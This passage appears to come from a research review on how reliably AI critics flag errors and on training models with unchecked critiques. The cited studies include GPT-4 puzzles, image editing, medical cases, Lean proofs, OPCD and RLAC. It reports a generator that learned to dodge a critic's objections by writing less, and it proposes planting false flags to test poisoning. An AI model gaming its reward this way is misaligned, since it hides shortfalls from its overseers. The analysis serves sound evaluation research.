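Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised.

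In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 wrote an answer, judged it, and tried again with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or ran out of rounds. In other versions, a program that always judged correctly replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Depending on the version, the program reported only that the answer was wrong, also named the first error, or listed every error. In the last version, the program gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question again, with no history, until an answer passed or it had made 15 attempts.

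| Problems solved (of 100) | One answer | Self-critique | Program: verdict only | Program: first error | Program: all errors | Program: 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans in ordinary Blocksworld, where self-critique raised the score. In the version published in 2025, Stechly and colleagues therefore limit their claim of a collapse to most of the puzzles.

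The program raised the score on every puzzle, but it is fairer to compare a system that gets up to 15 attempts with the fresh attempts rather than with a single answer. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the fresh attempts did about as well as any kind of feedback, and on the other two puzzles they achieved more than half the gain from the best feedback. The extra attempts were nearly useless without the program. Taking the most common of 15 answers instead of the first one to pass the check gave scores of 6, 14, 42 and 4. Most of the gain therefore came from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a right one.

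Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of detail made very little difference. In three of the puzzles, the scores do differ by only a few problems in 100. But in Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 87 problems when the program named the first faulty step, 60 when it gave only the verdict, and 68 with fresh attempts. Naming the first faulty step didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, although the underlying puzzle was identical. Correct, specific flags seem to have helped GPT-4 only when it understood the puzzle well enough to use them.

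We can't infer current models' error rates as judges from GPT-4's. But the fresh-attempt control is still necessary, because a better model also benefits more from a second attempt.

### What a correct verdict adds

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of choosing which answers to revise. Fifteen models, all from before 2025, critiqued and corrected a fixed set of answers, and the share that were right fell from 48.4% to an average of 46.5%. When the researchers used the answer key to restrict correction to the wrong answers, the average rose to 55.1%.

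These three figures are enough to estimate the harm and recovery rates. With the key, no right answer could change, so the 6.7-point gain came from the 51.6% of answers that were initially wrong, a recovery rate of about 13%. If the models fixed the same number of wrong answers without the key, the 8.6 points lost without it are right answers that they changed to wrong ones. Dividing 8.6 by the 48.4% of answers that were initially right gives a harm rate of about 18%. By the same calculation, GPT-4, the strongest model tested, had a recovery rate of 51% and a harm rate of 10%.

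A perfect selector removes the harm but can't raise the recovery rate. GPT-3.5 scored 61.2% when the answer key was used, less than the 62.7% it would have scored by ignoring the supplied answers and solving the problems itself.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested models that revised their answers using verified feedback. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 answered 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning. Each model then received a message that stated whether its answer was right, without revealing the right option, and invited it to reconsider.

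When the message confirmed the answer, the models kept it in 97% to 99.9% of cases. This harm rate is low, but a program could have reduced it to zero by not asking for a second answer. When the message rejected the answer, the models found the right one in 16.8% to 41.3% of cases. Random guessing among the other three options would succeed 33.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large found the right answer only about 17% of the time, even though the verdict was completely reliable, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or chosen another wrong one.

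### Correct instructions for an image editor

A fuller comparison comes from image generation, where a program can check the place and direction of a correction as well as the verdict. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) used 2,212 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from short prompts, such as a request for four handbags. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. By its measure, 888 images were right and 1,324 had failed.

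The ordinary critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. For each image, it could keep the image, write an instruction for an editing model, or refer the image for review, which also left it unchanged. For comparison, a program turned the detector's findings into correct instructions. If the prompt specified four handbags and the detector found two, the instruction was to add two more, for a total of exactly four. A generic instruction, sent with every image, quoted the prompt and directed the editor to satisfy it, or to leave the image alone if it was already correct.

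The researchers also trained a version of the critic on correct instructions for images from other prompts. The images and the editor were the same throughout.

| Source of the instructions | Failed images repaired | Right images broken | Images right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 40.1% |
| Generic instruction | 246 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Ordinary critic | 226 | 23 | 49.3% |
| Trained critic | 420 | 18 | 58.3% |
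| Correct instructions | 512 | 0 | 63.3% |

The last row shows zero because the program wrote instructions only for images that had failed, so it had no chance to break a correct image. Correct instructions still did some damage. Of the 812 images that remained wrong, 9.5% (about 77) now violated a requirement they had met before the edit. The table doesn't count this damage because the images were wrong both before and after.

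The generic instruction repaired more images than the eight-billion-parameter critic did. The critic finished slightly ahead overall only because it left alone most of the images that were already correct, and the difference between the two totals could be due to chance.

The critic's diagnoses explain why it repaired so few images. It identified the right kind of error and the right object in 39% of the failed images. It referred another 35% for review and kept 12% as correct. When the detector had found too few objects, the critic asked the editor to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times. The detector may have missed an object in some of those images, but many of the removal instructions were probably the opposite of the correct edit.

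### The share of the gap closed

The difference between the scores with correct instructions and with a critic's instructions shows how far the critic's instructions fall short. Agarwal and colleagues call it the instruction gap. It isn't a strict maximum, because each correct instruction is only one of several valid edits, and another might have worked better. They calculate it from GenEval's main score, which gives equal weight to six kinds of task and so differs slightly from the percentages in the table. The ordinary critic scored 50.9, the trained critic 59.4 and the correct instructions 64.3. The share of the gap that training closed is

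$$\frac{59.4-50.9}{64.3-50.9}=\frac{8.5}{13.4}\approx 63\%$$

This measure is useful because it separates the critic's shortcomings from the editor's. A raw gain of 8.5 points could be nearly all of the gain that correct instructions would produce, or only a small part.

The trained critic's share of the gain from correct instructions depends on the starting point. Measured from the unedited images, which scored 42.2, the critic gained 17.2 points, or 78% of the 22.1 points gained with correct instructions. Either way, the share compares score gains, not the number of failures repaired. The critic left 904 of the 1,324 failed images (68%) unrepaired.

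The 63% share also depends on who judges the images. The same detector supplied the correct instructions, the training labels and the final scores, so its mistakes favour the correct instructions and the trained critic. One person examined 40 repairs from each source and confirmed 80% of the ordinary critic's, 60% of the trained critic's and 70% of those made with correct instructions. Scaling the repairs by these rates and subtracting the broken images gives about 158, 234 and 358 net corrections, so the trained critic closed only 38% of the gap between the ordinary critic and the correct instructions. With automatic judges from a different benchmark, the average scores were 53.9, 61.2 and 61.5, and the trained critic closed 95% of the gap. The trained critic beat the ordinary one each time, but the 63% figure is much less certain than it looks.

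### Two rates from the same 23 images

The ordinary critic broke 23 right images. That is 2.6% of the 888 right images, but 35% of the 65 right images that it chose to edit. The two rates are related:

$$\frac{65}{888}\times\frac{23}{65}=\frac{23}{888}\approx 2.6\%$$

The harm rate, 2.6%, is the chance that the whole system breaks a correct image. Once the critic has wrongly asked for a change, that chance is 35%. A developer deciding whether to switch the system on needs the harm rate, while the 35% is the relevant figure for someone who has just received a flag on a good image.

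For the generic instruction, which went to every image, both rates are 63/888, or 7.1%. The critic therefore broke fewer correct images overall, but was about five times as likely to break one that it edited. Some of those 65 images may have been borderline cases that barely passed the detector. A false instruction to add or remove something also gives the editor a definite change to make, whereas the generic instruction tells it to leave correct images alone.

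The low harm rate is therefore fragile. When asked for its diagnoses in a more structured format, the same untrained critic flagged 22% of right images for editing instead of 7.3%. If 35% of those edits had broken the image, the harm rate would have been nearly 8%, slightly higher than with the generic instruction. Training reduced the unnecessary edits to 6.5% of right images, or about 58, but 18 of those images (31%) still broke, so training did little to make a false flag less dangerous.

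How much this matters depends on how often the generator fails. At these rates, the ordinary critic does more good than harm if the generator fails on more than about 13% of prompts, while the generic instruction does so only above about 28%. At a 20% failure rate, the critic would still help, but the generic instruction would do more harm than good.

### Failures that correct instructions left behind

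Of the 1,324 failed images, 812 (61%) were still wrong after the editor received a correct instruction. Agarwal and colleagues call this the editor gap. More than half of these images still lacked an object the instruction had asked for. In others, the editor applied the wrong colour or put an object in the wrong place. Counting tasks were the hardest, and the editor repaired only 38 of their 201 failures.

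A different editor left almost the same share unrepaired, 60.6%. A stronger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, made fewer faulty images, but correct instructions failed to repair 67.5% of them, presumably because the remaining errors were harder to fix. The critics' instructions sometimes repaired images that the correct ones did not. With the original editor and generator, this was true of 56 of the ordinary critic's 226 repairs and 30 of the trained critic's 420. But these repairs are few compared with the 812 failures, so better diagnoses alone would probably leave most of the failures unrepaired.

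The researchers also tested how much the place and direction add to a verified verdict. On a sample of 374 failed images, they compared giving the editor a correct instruction with discarding the image and generating a new one from the same prompt, which requires only the verdict. One new image solved the problem in 16% of cases and one correct edit in 37%. For counting, the two methods were about equal, with 15 successes for new images and 13 for edits out of 58, since an editor that can't count gains little from being told how many objects to add.

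This result is more favourable to detailed feedback than most of GPT-4's puzzle scores. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, got only 4.5% of prompts about positions right, so a new attempt at such a prompt nearly always fails too. Detailed feedback helps more when the reviser can do something the original generator can't.

### When verified feedback did worse

*CLAIMSCOPE* (Akhtar, 2026) compared verified feedback with generic feedback on mathematical claims. Qwen3-8B examined 72 claims, 39 false and 33 true. It had to decide whether each claim was valid, state what the claim covered, choose a correction if one was needed, and give a counterexample whenever it said a claim was wrong.

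The model then revised its report. With verified feedback, a program tested the model's counterexample and reported whether it disproved the claim and, if not, why. With generic feedback, the model received a message saying that the counterexample might be wrong and that no program had tested it. Both conditions started from the same drafts and used the same number of model calls. A report counted as acceptable if the verdict, scope and correction were right. It also had to include a working counterexample if the claim was false, and no counterexample if the claim was true.

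| | Generic feedback | Verified feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working counterexamples (39 false claims) | 15 | 23 |
| Acceptable reports on false claims (39) | 11 | 18 |
| Acceptable reports on true claims (33) | 9 | 7 |
| Acceptable reports in total (72) | 20 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts (72) | 47 | 46 |

Verified feedback did better overall, but worse on true claims and on verdicts. The gains were also narrow, because all seven reports that became acceptable only with verified feedback did so after the program flagged the same problem, a mismatch between two fields.

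One of these concerned a formula for a quantity that doubles at each step and then increases by an input. The model's counterexample described two steps but listed only one input, so the program rejected it. Once the model added the missing input, the counterexample worked. The quantity goes from 1 to 3 to 7, while the faulty formula gives 10. The first counterexample had targeted the right fault, but the model had filled in the form incorrectly.

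Akhtar later took the original drafts and set the number of steps equal to the number of inputs. This rule produced the same 25 acceptable reports without a second call to the model. He chose the rule after seeing the results, so this isn't an independent test, but it shows that the benefit didn't depend on the model doing better mathematics.

Acting as the critic, the model called all 39 false claims false in its drafts, but it also called 26 of the 33 true claims false. The program rejected its counterexample for each of these 26 false flags, yet the model withdrew none of them. A failed counterexample doesn't prove a claim true, because a better one might exist, but the rejections should have made the model less confident.

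A designer could take that decision away from the model by ignoring any accusation without a working counterexample. Applied to the revised reports, this rule would dismiss every accusation against a true claim and uphold 23 of the 39 against false ones, giving 56 correct verdicts out of 72 instead of 46. The same program is therefore more useful for filtering the flags than for advising the model that wrote them, although the filter would miss 16 real errors.

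The study is small, and many of its claims share a formula. After grouping identical claims, Akhtar estimates the advantage in acceptable reports at 9.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19.8. The scoring is also lenient towards true claims. A program that declared every claim true and gave no counterexamples would produce 33 acceptable reports, more than the model did with either kind of feedback.

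### Rejecting a decision and correcting it

A patient's condition changes while the reviser is working, unlike the truth of a mathematical claim. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems in stages. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by then and chose tests, treatments and next steps. The cases were old records and teaching examples, so no patient was affected.

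When an automatic judge found the first serious error in a case, the researchers continued the case from that point in several ways, giving the system no feedback, a bare message that its decision was not accepted and it should reconsider, or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians then rated the results for 150 such errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

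| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next stage | New, potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The bare rejection was almost useless. Every version included new test results at the next stage, which probably account for most of the 24% that resolved without feedback. Explaining the error tripled the share resolved, and the explanation worked as well in ordinary prose (72.6%) as in separate fields.

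But new problems were also 10.5 percentage points more common after the correction than after a rejection (95% interval, 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error resolved, an acceptable decision and no new unsafe problem. A study that checked only whether the original error was gone would have missed both results.

Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections go out of date. A system may keep following advice after a new test result has made it wrong. In support, they found that claims without backing in the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction, compared with 13% after a rejection. Those shares account for only about a third of the increase. A system that changes its plan may also have more opportunities to make new mistakes than one that carries on.

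The corrections were not fully verified either. A language model wrote them from the automatic judge's description of the error. Clinicians rated 72% of the corrections as valid and confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In those 84 cases, corrections resolved the error 54 points more often than bare rejections did, but new problems were still 11 points more common with corrections. False flags therefore can't explain the extra problems, though some corrections may have proposed the wrong remedy for a real error.

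### Repairing a failed answer or starting again

Even a true flag in the right place, given to a capable reviser, may be less useful than starting from scratch. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested this with proofs in Lean, where the proof checker reports an error it actually encountered. They took one failed proof for each of 167 hard competition problems and gave Qwen3.6-27B four new attempts under each of several conditions.

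| What the prompt contained besides the theorem | Problems solved (of 167) |
|---|---|
| A request for a correct proof | 45 |
| The request and a notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 |
| The same, plus the failed proof | 18 |
| The same, plus the failed proof and an error message from another problem | 26 |
| The same, plus the failed proof and its own error message | 40 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence here that it matters whether feedback is true. In both, the failed proof and the style of the message were the same, but the model solved 14 more problems when the message belonged to the proof. When Li and Li chose a wrong message of similar length and type, the model solved 27 problems, so form alone doesn't explain the difference.

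Yet the model did no better with the true error message than when it started from scratch, because including the failed proof in the prompt hurt its performance. The model copied that proof in 16.6% of its attempts, and the error message did little more than offset the harm. Much of the message's benefit came from 50 failed proofs written in the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the current checker rejects. On these, the true message raised the number of problems solved from 8 to 25, compared with an increase from 10 to 15 on the other 117.

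DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model that specialises in proofs, fared worse. It solved 34 of 137 problems from scratch and 12 when it was given its failed proof with the true error message. When it was given the failed proof without a message, it copied that proof in 60.8% of its attempts.

More rounds of repair did not reverse the result. Li and Li gave both models up to 64 attempts at sets of 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when its prompt included its earlier failures and their error messages, compared with 62.8% when its attempts were independent. With so few problems, this difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with independent attempts, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Repair also took far more compute, because Qwen's prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens with the history and 115 without it.

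A team with a reliable checker can therefore discard wrong answers and keep trying until the checker accepts a right one. A team with only an unchecked critic cannot rely on this method, because the critic may reject the right answer, as GPT-4 did with nearly all of its correct colourings.

Verification reliably helps by keeping correct answers away from the reviser, however poor the reviser is. Confirming the location and direction of a fault helps further only if the reviser can make the change. This added benefit can be large, as it was for the medical decisions and the Blocksworld plans. But a correct flag can't enable an image editor to count, stop a model from copying its own failed proof, or keep medical advice current after the next test result.

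## Training models on unchecked critiques

A reviser that acts on a false flag can spoil one answer. If developers also train the model on the critique, the flag can change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and so affect answers the critic never saw. A model trained on the false flag about the two dots might reject paths containing two dots in every file function it writes later, and people reading those functions would have no critique to check.

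A model often improves its answer after reading a critique, so developers train on critiques to get that improvement without running a critic every time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) says that such training "compiles away" the need for feedback. Users then get the effects of the critiques, good or bad, without seeing the critiques themselves.

### On-policy critique distillation

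After testing weak critics on models they had not trained, Jin and colleagues used weak critiques to train the stronger model, a method they call on-policy critique distillation (OPCD). "On-policy" means that the model learns from answers it has just written, and "distillation" means training one model to match another's output. Here both are the same model, with and without a critique in its prompt. Each round has five steps.

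1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. A weaker model critiques each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer after reading its critique.
4. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.
5. The strong model learns to produce, without the critique, the probabilities it produces with the critique in its prompt.

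The last step uses the original answer and ignores the revised one. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. The training program goes through the original answer and computes these probabilities twice at each position, once with the critique (the teacher) and once without it (the student). The loss adds up the differences over all positions and averages the totals over the kept examples:

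$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y,f)\in S}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of kept examples, $x$ the question, $y$ the original answer, $f$ the critique, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model's probabilities. The bar means that the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during an update, so only the student moves. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal:

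$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose that a file function can continue in only two ways, by opening the file or by first rejecting paths with two dots. The model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.3 and 0.7 when the false flag is in its prompt. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}\approx 0.79$$

Training reduces this number by making the rejection more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the flag is true.

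### What a critique does to the training signal

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) measured how a critique changes these probabilities. They had GPT-5.2 and the small model Qwen3-1.7B each critique wrong answers that Qwen3-1.7B had given to logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems. Both critics could see the reference solution. The researchers compared each critique's effect with that of a placebo, a critique from a different problem.

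GPT-5.2's critiques made Qwen less likely to repeat what it had written just after its first error. The drop was 0.54 to 0.90 standard deviations of the signal's normal variation within the answer, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for Qwen's own critiques. Qwen's critiques were also much worse at finding errors. They quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 18% to 21% of the answers, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2's.

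A false flag on a sound step would probably have the same effect, making the correct continuation less likely. Even GPT-5.2's critiques led to some doubt after sound sentences. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the model's most likely next word at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors and 7.7% of those after sound sentences. When the model was given the reference solution instead of a critique, both figures were 4.9%.

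True feedback can also suppress correct reasoning. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained the same small model on step-by-step feedback from a larger one. When the feedback only marked a step as correct, without repeating it, the teacher gave the student's correct text a lower probability than the student had. Copying the correct steps into the feedback word for word solved the problem. So a critique that is safe to show to a reviser may still be unsuitable for training.

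Some evidence suggests that errors in the training signal matter less than this implies. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports that students improved at about the same rate with or without noisy teacher signals in their training answers. But that experiment used a teacher's token-by-token scores, where scattered errors can partly cancel out. A critic that makes the same false claim about every file function pushes the model in the same direction each time.

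### What the filter lets through

The filter in OPCD needs an answer key, although Jin and colleagues motivate their work with tasks that may lack reliable labels. Both of the filter's checks must succeed, as with the multiplied rewards in DeepSeekMath-V2.

Neither the tests nor the rubric establishes that the flagged fault exists. A reviser may ignore the false flag about the two dots and fix the `startswith` error instead, so the revised function passes its tests. The flag could also pass the rubric because it sounds like useful guidance. Training would then make the model more likely to reject paths with two dots, even though the successful revision didn't reject them.

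A worthless critique can also pass the outcome check by luck. If a reviser is right 38% of the time regardless of the critique, then 38% of worthless critiques pass, and only the rubric can filter them out.

The filter also accepts critiques of answers that were already correct. In the earlier test on IFEval, a set of checkable instructions, 61.6% of first answers and 72.1% of revised answers were correct, so between 47% and 85% of the correct revisions came from answers that were already correct. If training went similarly, many of the critiques that passed the outcome check were of correct answers. Any advice in them was either false or about something the check doesn't test.

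A false flag may then stay in the training set. The paper's text describes a new set of critiques in each epoch, or round of training, but its pseudocode adds the new critiques to the previous set. If the software follows the pseudocode, the model trains on an accepted false flag again in every later epoch.

### How much the model improved

Jin and colleagues report mean@8, the average accuracy over eight sampled answers per question. On IFEval, Phi-4's score rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. On 121 science questions from GPQA, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% but ended at 39.26%.

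The researchers evaluated the model repeatedly during training on the same validation questions and reported its best score, which tends to be too high because the scores are noisy. On IFEval this hardly matters, because the last score almost equals the best one. On GPQA the best score was a gain of 4.5 points, but the ten scores after training began average 40.5%, a gain of 2.3 points. The final gain was 1.0 point, or about ten more right answers out of 968.

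Training loss rose from 4.1 to 16.1 on GPQA but fell from 10.0 to about 2 on IFEval. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques are less reliable for science questions, which need several correct steps in a row.

The researchers did not train a comparison model on unfiltered critiques, or on the same answer key without critiques. Developers can use an answer key alone to train a model, by rewarding correct outputs in ordinary reinforcement learning. The IFEval result is good evidence that the whole procedure works on that task, but it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

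### Rewarding a critic for better revisions

OPCD leaves the critic unchanged. Other methods train the critic by rewarding it when the revised answer is good. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three such rewards on school maths problems, using a critic built on Qwen2.5-3B and a fixed reviser.

| First answer → revised answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for the change | Reward for correction |
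|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the critic for correct revisions and rewarding it for the change in correctness both made it too cautious. The reviser changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. This similarity is expected because, for any given first answer, the two rewards differ only by a constant that the critic can't influence. When most first answers are right, a critic can earn most of the available reward by leaving them alone.

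The reward for correction had the opposite effect and made the critic aggressive. This reward is five times as large for repairing a wrong answer as for keeping a right one, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.2$ in the break-even rule. The critic's advice repaired more wrong answers but did little to reduce the number of right answers that became wrong.

Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. A reward based only on the revision credits the critic for the reviser's work and doesn't directly test the critic's judgment.

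Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. In the first, they reward it only for correctly judging the initial answer. In the second, they keep that reward, add one for correct revisions, and penalise the critic for drifting far from its first-stage version. On competition problems from MATH, 82.8% of the critic's verdicts and 48.6% of the revised answers were correct. CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision, scored 69.3% and 46.1%. The two-stage method scored 77.7% and 47.3% when the verdict reward and drift penalty were removed from the second stage.

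*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a model that critiques its own reasoning as it writes. After supervised training, the model called only 4% of its answers wrong, although 27% were. Rewarding right answers improved its error detection only modestly. When the researchers also rewarded accurate critiques, it called 21% wrong, although 29% were.

A critique can reach a correct verdict based on a false flag. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) treats critiques that have a correct verdict but wrong reasoning as noise in the reward, and reports that reducing this noise improved both critiques and answers.

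Xi and colleagues also roughly estimate how many poor critiques an outcome check would let through. They collected 600 critiques that had led to the correction of a wrong answer and had GPT-4o judge them against the reference solutions. GPT-4o rated 93.3% as high-quality, which leaves about 40 that were not. In about 23 cases, the critic had approved a wrong answer and the reviser had corrected it anyway. These rates are low, but they come from a trained critic, and the sample excludes critiques of right answers.

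Without an answer key, a developer can have another model judge whether a critique led to a better answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critic according to how often a judge model prefers the revised answer to the original. With a small Llama 2 critic, this method, called refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), raised GPT-4's preference score for the revised answers from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training the critic to write critiques that the judge rated highly raised the score only to 72.3%. But RCO's reward doesn't require either the flag or the revision to be correct, so the critic learns to encourage confident errors if the judge prefers them.

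### A critic that sees the answer

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents CriticOPD, which uses the answer key before the critic writes anything. CriticOPD addresses a problem with ordinary on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher scores each token a student writes. The teacher becomes less reliable when the student has made a mistake. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started from the beginning, but only 29% of the time when it continued from late in a student's wrong solution, where it often reached the same wrong answer as the student.

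The teacher was still fairly good at pointing out errors. In one test, it listed errors in the students' wrong solutions without seeing the reference answer. Qwen3-8B, which could see the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real, depending on how likely the teacher was to finish the solution correctly. If the judge was right, the false-flag rate was 19% to 27%. Steps that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake counted as real errors. All the solutions had wrong final answers, so the test doesn't measure how often the teacher would flag a correct solution.

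During training, the teacher critiques only wrong or unfinished solutions, and it sees the reference answer while writing each critique. The student keeps its solution up to the last listed error and rewrites the rest with the critique and the reference answer in its prompt. The teacher also sees both when it scores the rewritten part, but the student learns from those scores without seeing either. Nobody checks the listed errors or requires the rewrite to be correct before the student learns from it.

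Giving the critic the correct answer doesn't guarantee that its flags are true. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) notes that critics sometimes stick to their wrong understanding even after seeing the correct answer.

A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 54.7% over six sets of maths problems when trained with CriticOPD, compared with 50.1% when trained with ordinary distillation. When the researchers replaced the critic's feedback with a generic message that the solution contained errors and needed redoing, the student averaged 52.9%, which kept about three-fifths of the gain. In that version, the student still started its rewrite after the last error the critic had listed, so it had a verified verdict that the solution was wrong but an unverified location for the error. The student trained with CriticOPD also wrote answers almost twice as long as the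 ordinarily distilled student's, and it did worse when answers had to fit within 8,000 tokens.

The researchers also measured something close to a harm rate by having both students continue partial solutions written by an untrained student. The two did equally well on average when the original solution had ended in a right answer, but the CriticOPD student succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often when the original had ended in a wrong one. It had learned to recover from mistakes without becoming more likely to abandon sound work. But CriticOPD never trains on critiques of right answers, so this test doesn't measure the effect of training on them.

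### A validator for every alleged fault

*RLAC* (2025) uses an external validator to check the critic's flags. The critic names one fault in each output of a second model, the generator. If the validator finds that the fault is real, the training favours the critic's flag and counts against the generator's output, and if not, it does the reverse. Because both models learn, the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses.

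In the first task, the generator writes short biographies, and the critic quotes a claim it considers wrong and gives the sentence number. The validator confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, so the critic can't invent one, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic supplies a test input as evidence of the error. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference program on that input and compares the results. Another model wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept only those that did well on the dataset's tests. A mistake in a reference program can still make a false flag appear correct.

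In one experiment, the researchers replaced the validator's decisions about biographies with random ones and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random decisions | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Real validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Real validator, critic not trained | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |

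The improvement depended entirely on the validator. Random decisions are an extreme case, because even an unchecked critic's flags are usually better than chance. But this critic did need checking, since by the sixteenth round of training about 60% of the statements it flagged as errors were correct. Its instructions required it to name an error in every biography, and the generator was making fewer errors.

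The last row of the table shows another way training can go wrong. With a critic that didn't learn, the generator got the highest share of facts right but stated fewer correct facts than before training. It had learned to avoid the critic's objections partly by writing less.

### What each method checks

| Method | Model that learns | What the check establishes | When | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
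| OPCD | Answering model | The revision is right, and the critique is relevant and useful | After revision | Answer key and rubric |
| Critique-RL | Critic | The critic's verdict is correct, and the revision is right | After the critique and after revision | Answer key |
| RCO | Critic | The revision is better than the original | After revision | Judge model |
| CriticOPD | Answering model | The first answer is wrong or unfinished | Before the critique | Answer key |
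| RLAC | Both | The alleged fault exists | After the flag, before any reward | Wikipedia lookup or program execution |

Of these methods, only RLAC checks each flag before a model learns from it. It can because its flags concern facts the validator can look up or programs it can run. Many useful criticisms can't be checked in either way.

With the other methods, developers can't find the false flags by studying the training records more closely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a similar result for training with an imperfect check on answers. Suppose the check accepts exactly the same answers in two cases, but all of them are right in one case and some are wrong in the other. The model receives the same rewards and changes in the same way, so the records have the same distribution, and no program can distinguish the two cases using only the records.

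The same reasoning applies to critiques that pass a filter. The record of a pass doesn't show whether the critique's flag was true, so finding the false flags requires new evidence, such as an expert's judgment of a sample. Moya and colleagues used true labels for some of the accepted answers to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and increased the number of right answers.

### The missing experiment

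None of these studies compares unfiltered, filtered and verified critiques in otherwise identical training. Such an experiment would start every run with the same model, questions, first answers and weak critic. One run would use all the critiques, another only those that pass the OPCD filter, and a third only those whose flags a test, a proof checker or an expert had confirmed. Each run would need the same number of training examples, since a strict filter also leaves fewer of them. A fourth run, with a generic message in place of each critique, would show how much of any gain comes from the critiques' content.

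The researchers should then report harm rates on questions that weren't used in training. After training, the harm rate is the share of questions the model used to get right and now gets wrong, measured over several attempts because answers also change by chance. An average score can't replace it, because different harm rates can produce the same average. For example, OPCD's best GPQA score is 4.45 points above the starting score. The model could have gained those points by losing no right answers and correcting 7% of the wrong ones, or by losing 10% of the right answers and correcting 13% of the wrong ones.

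Planting false flags would directly test whether they last through filtering and training. The researchers could add the claim about the two dots to the training critiques at several known rates, record how often each filter removes it, and then have the trained models write new file functions. Running those functions on `/safedir/2025/../2026/plan.txt` would show how many times the false claim has to appear in training before a model's functions start rejecting legitimate files.
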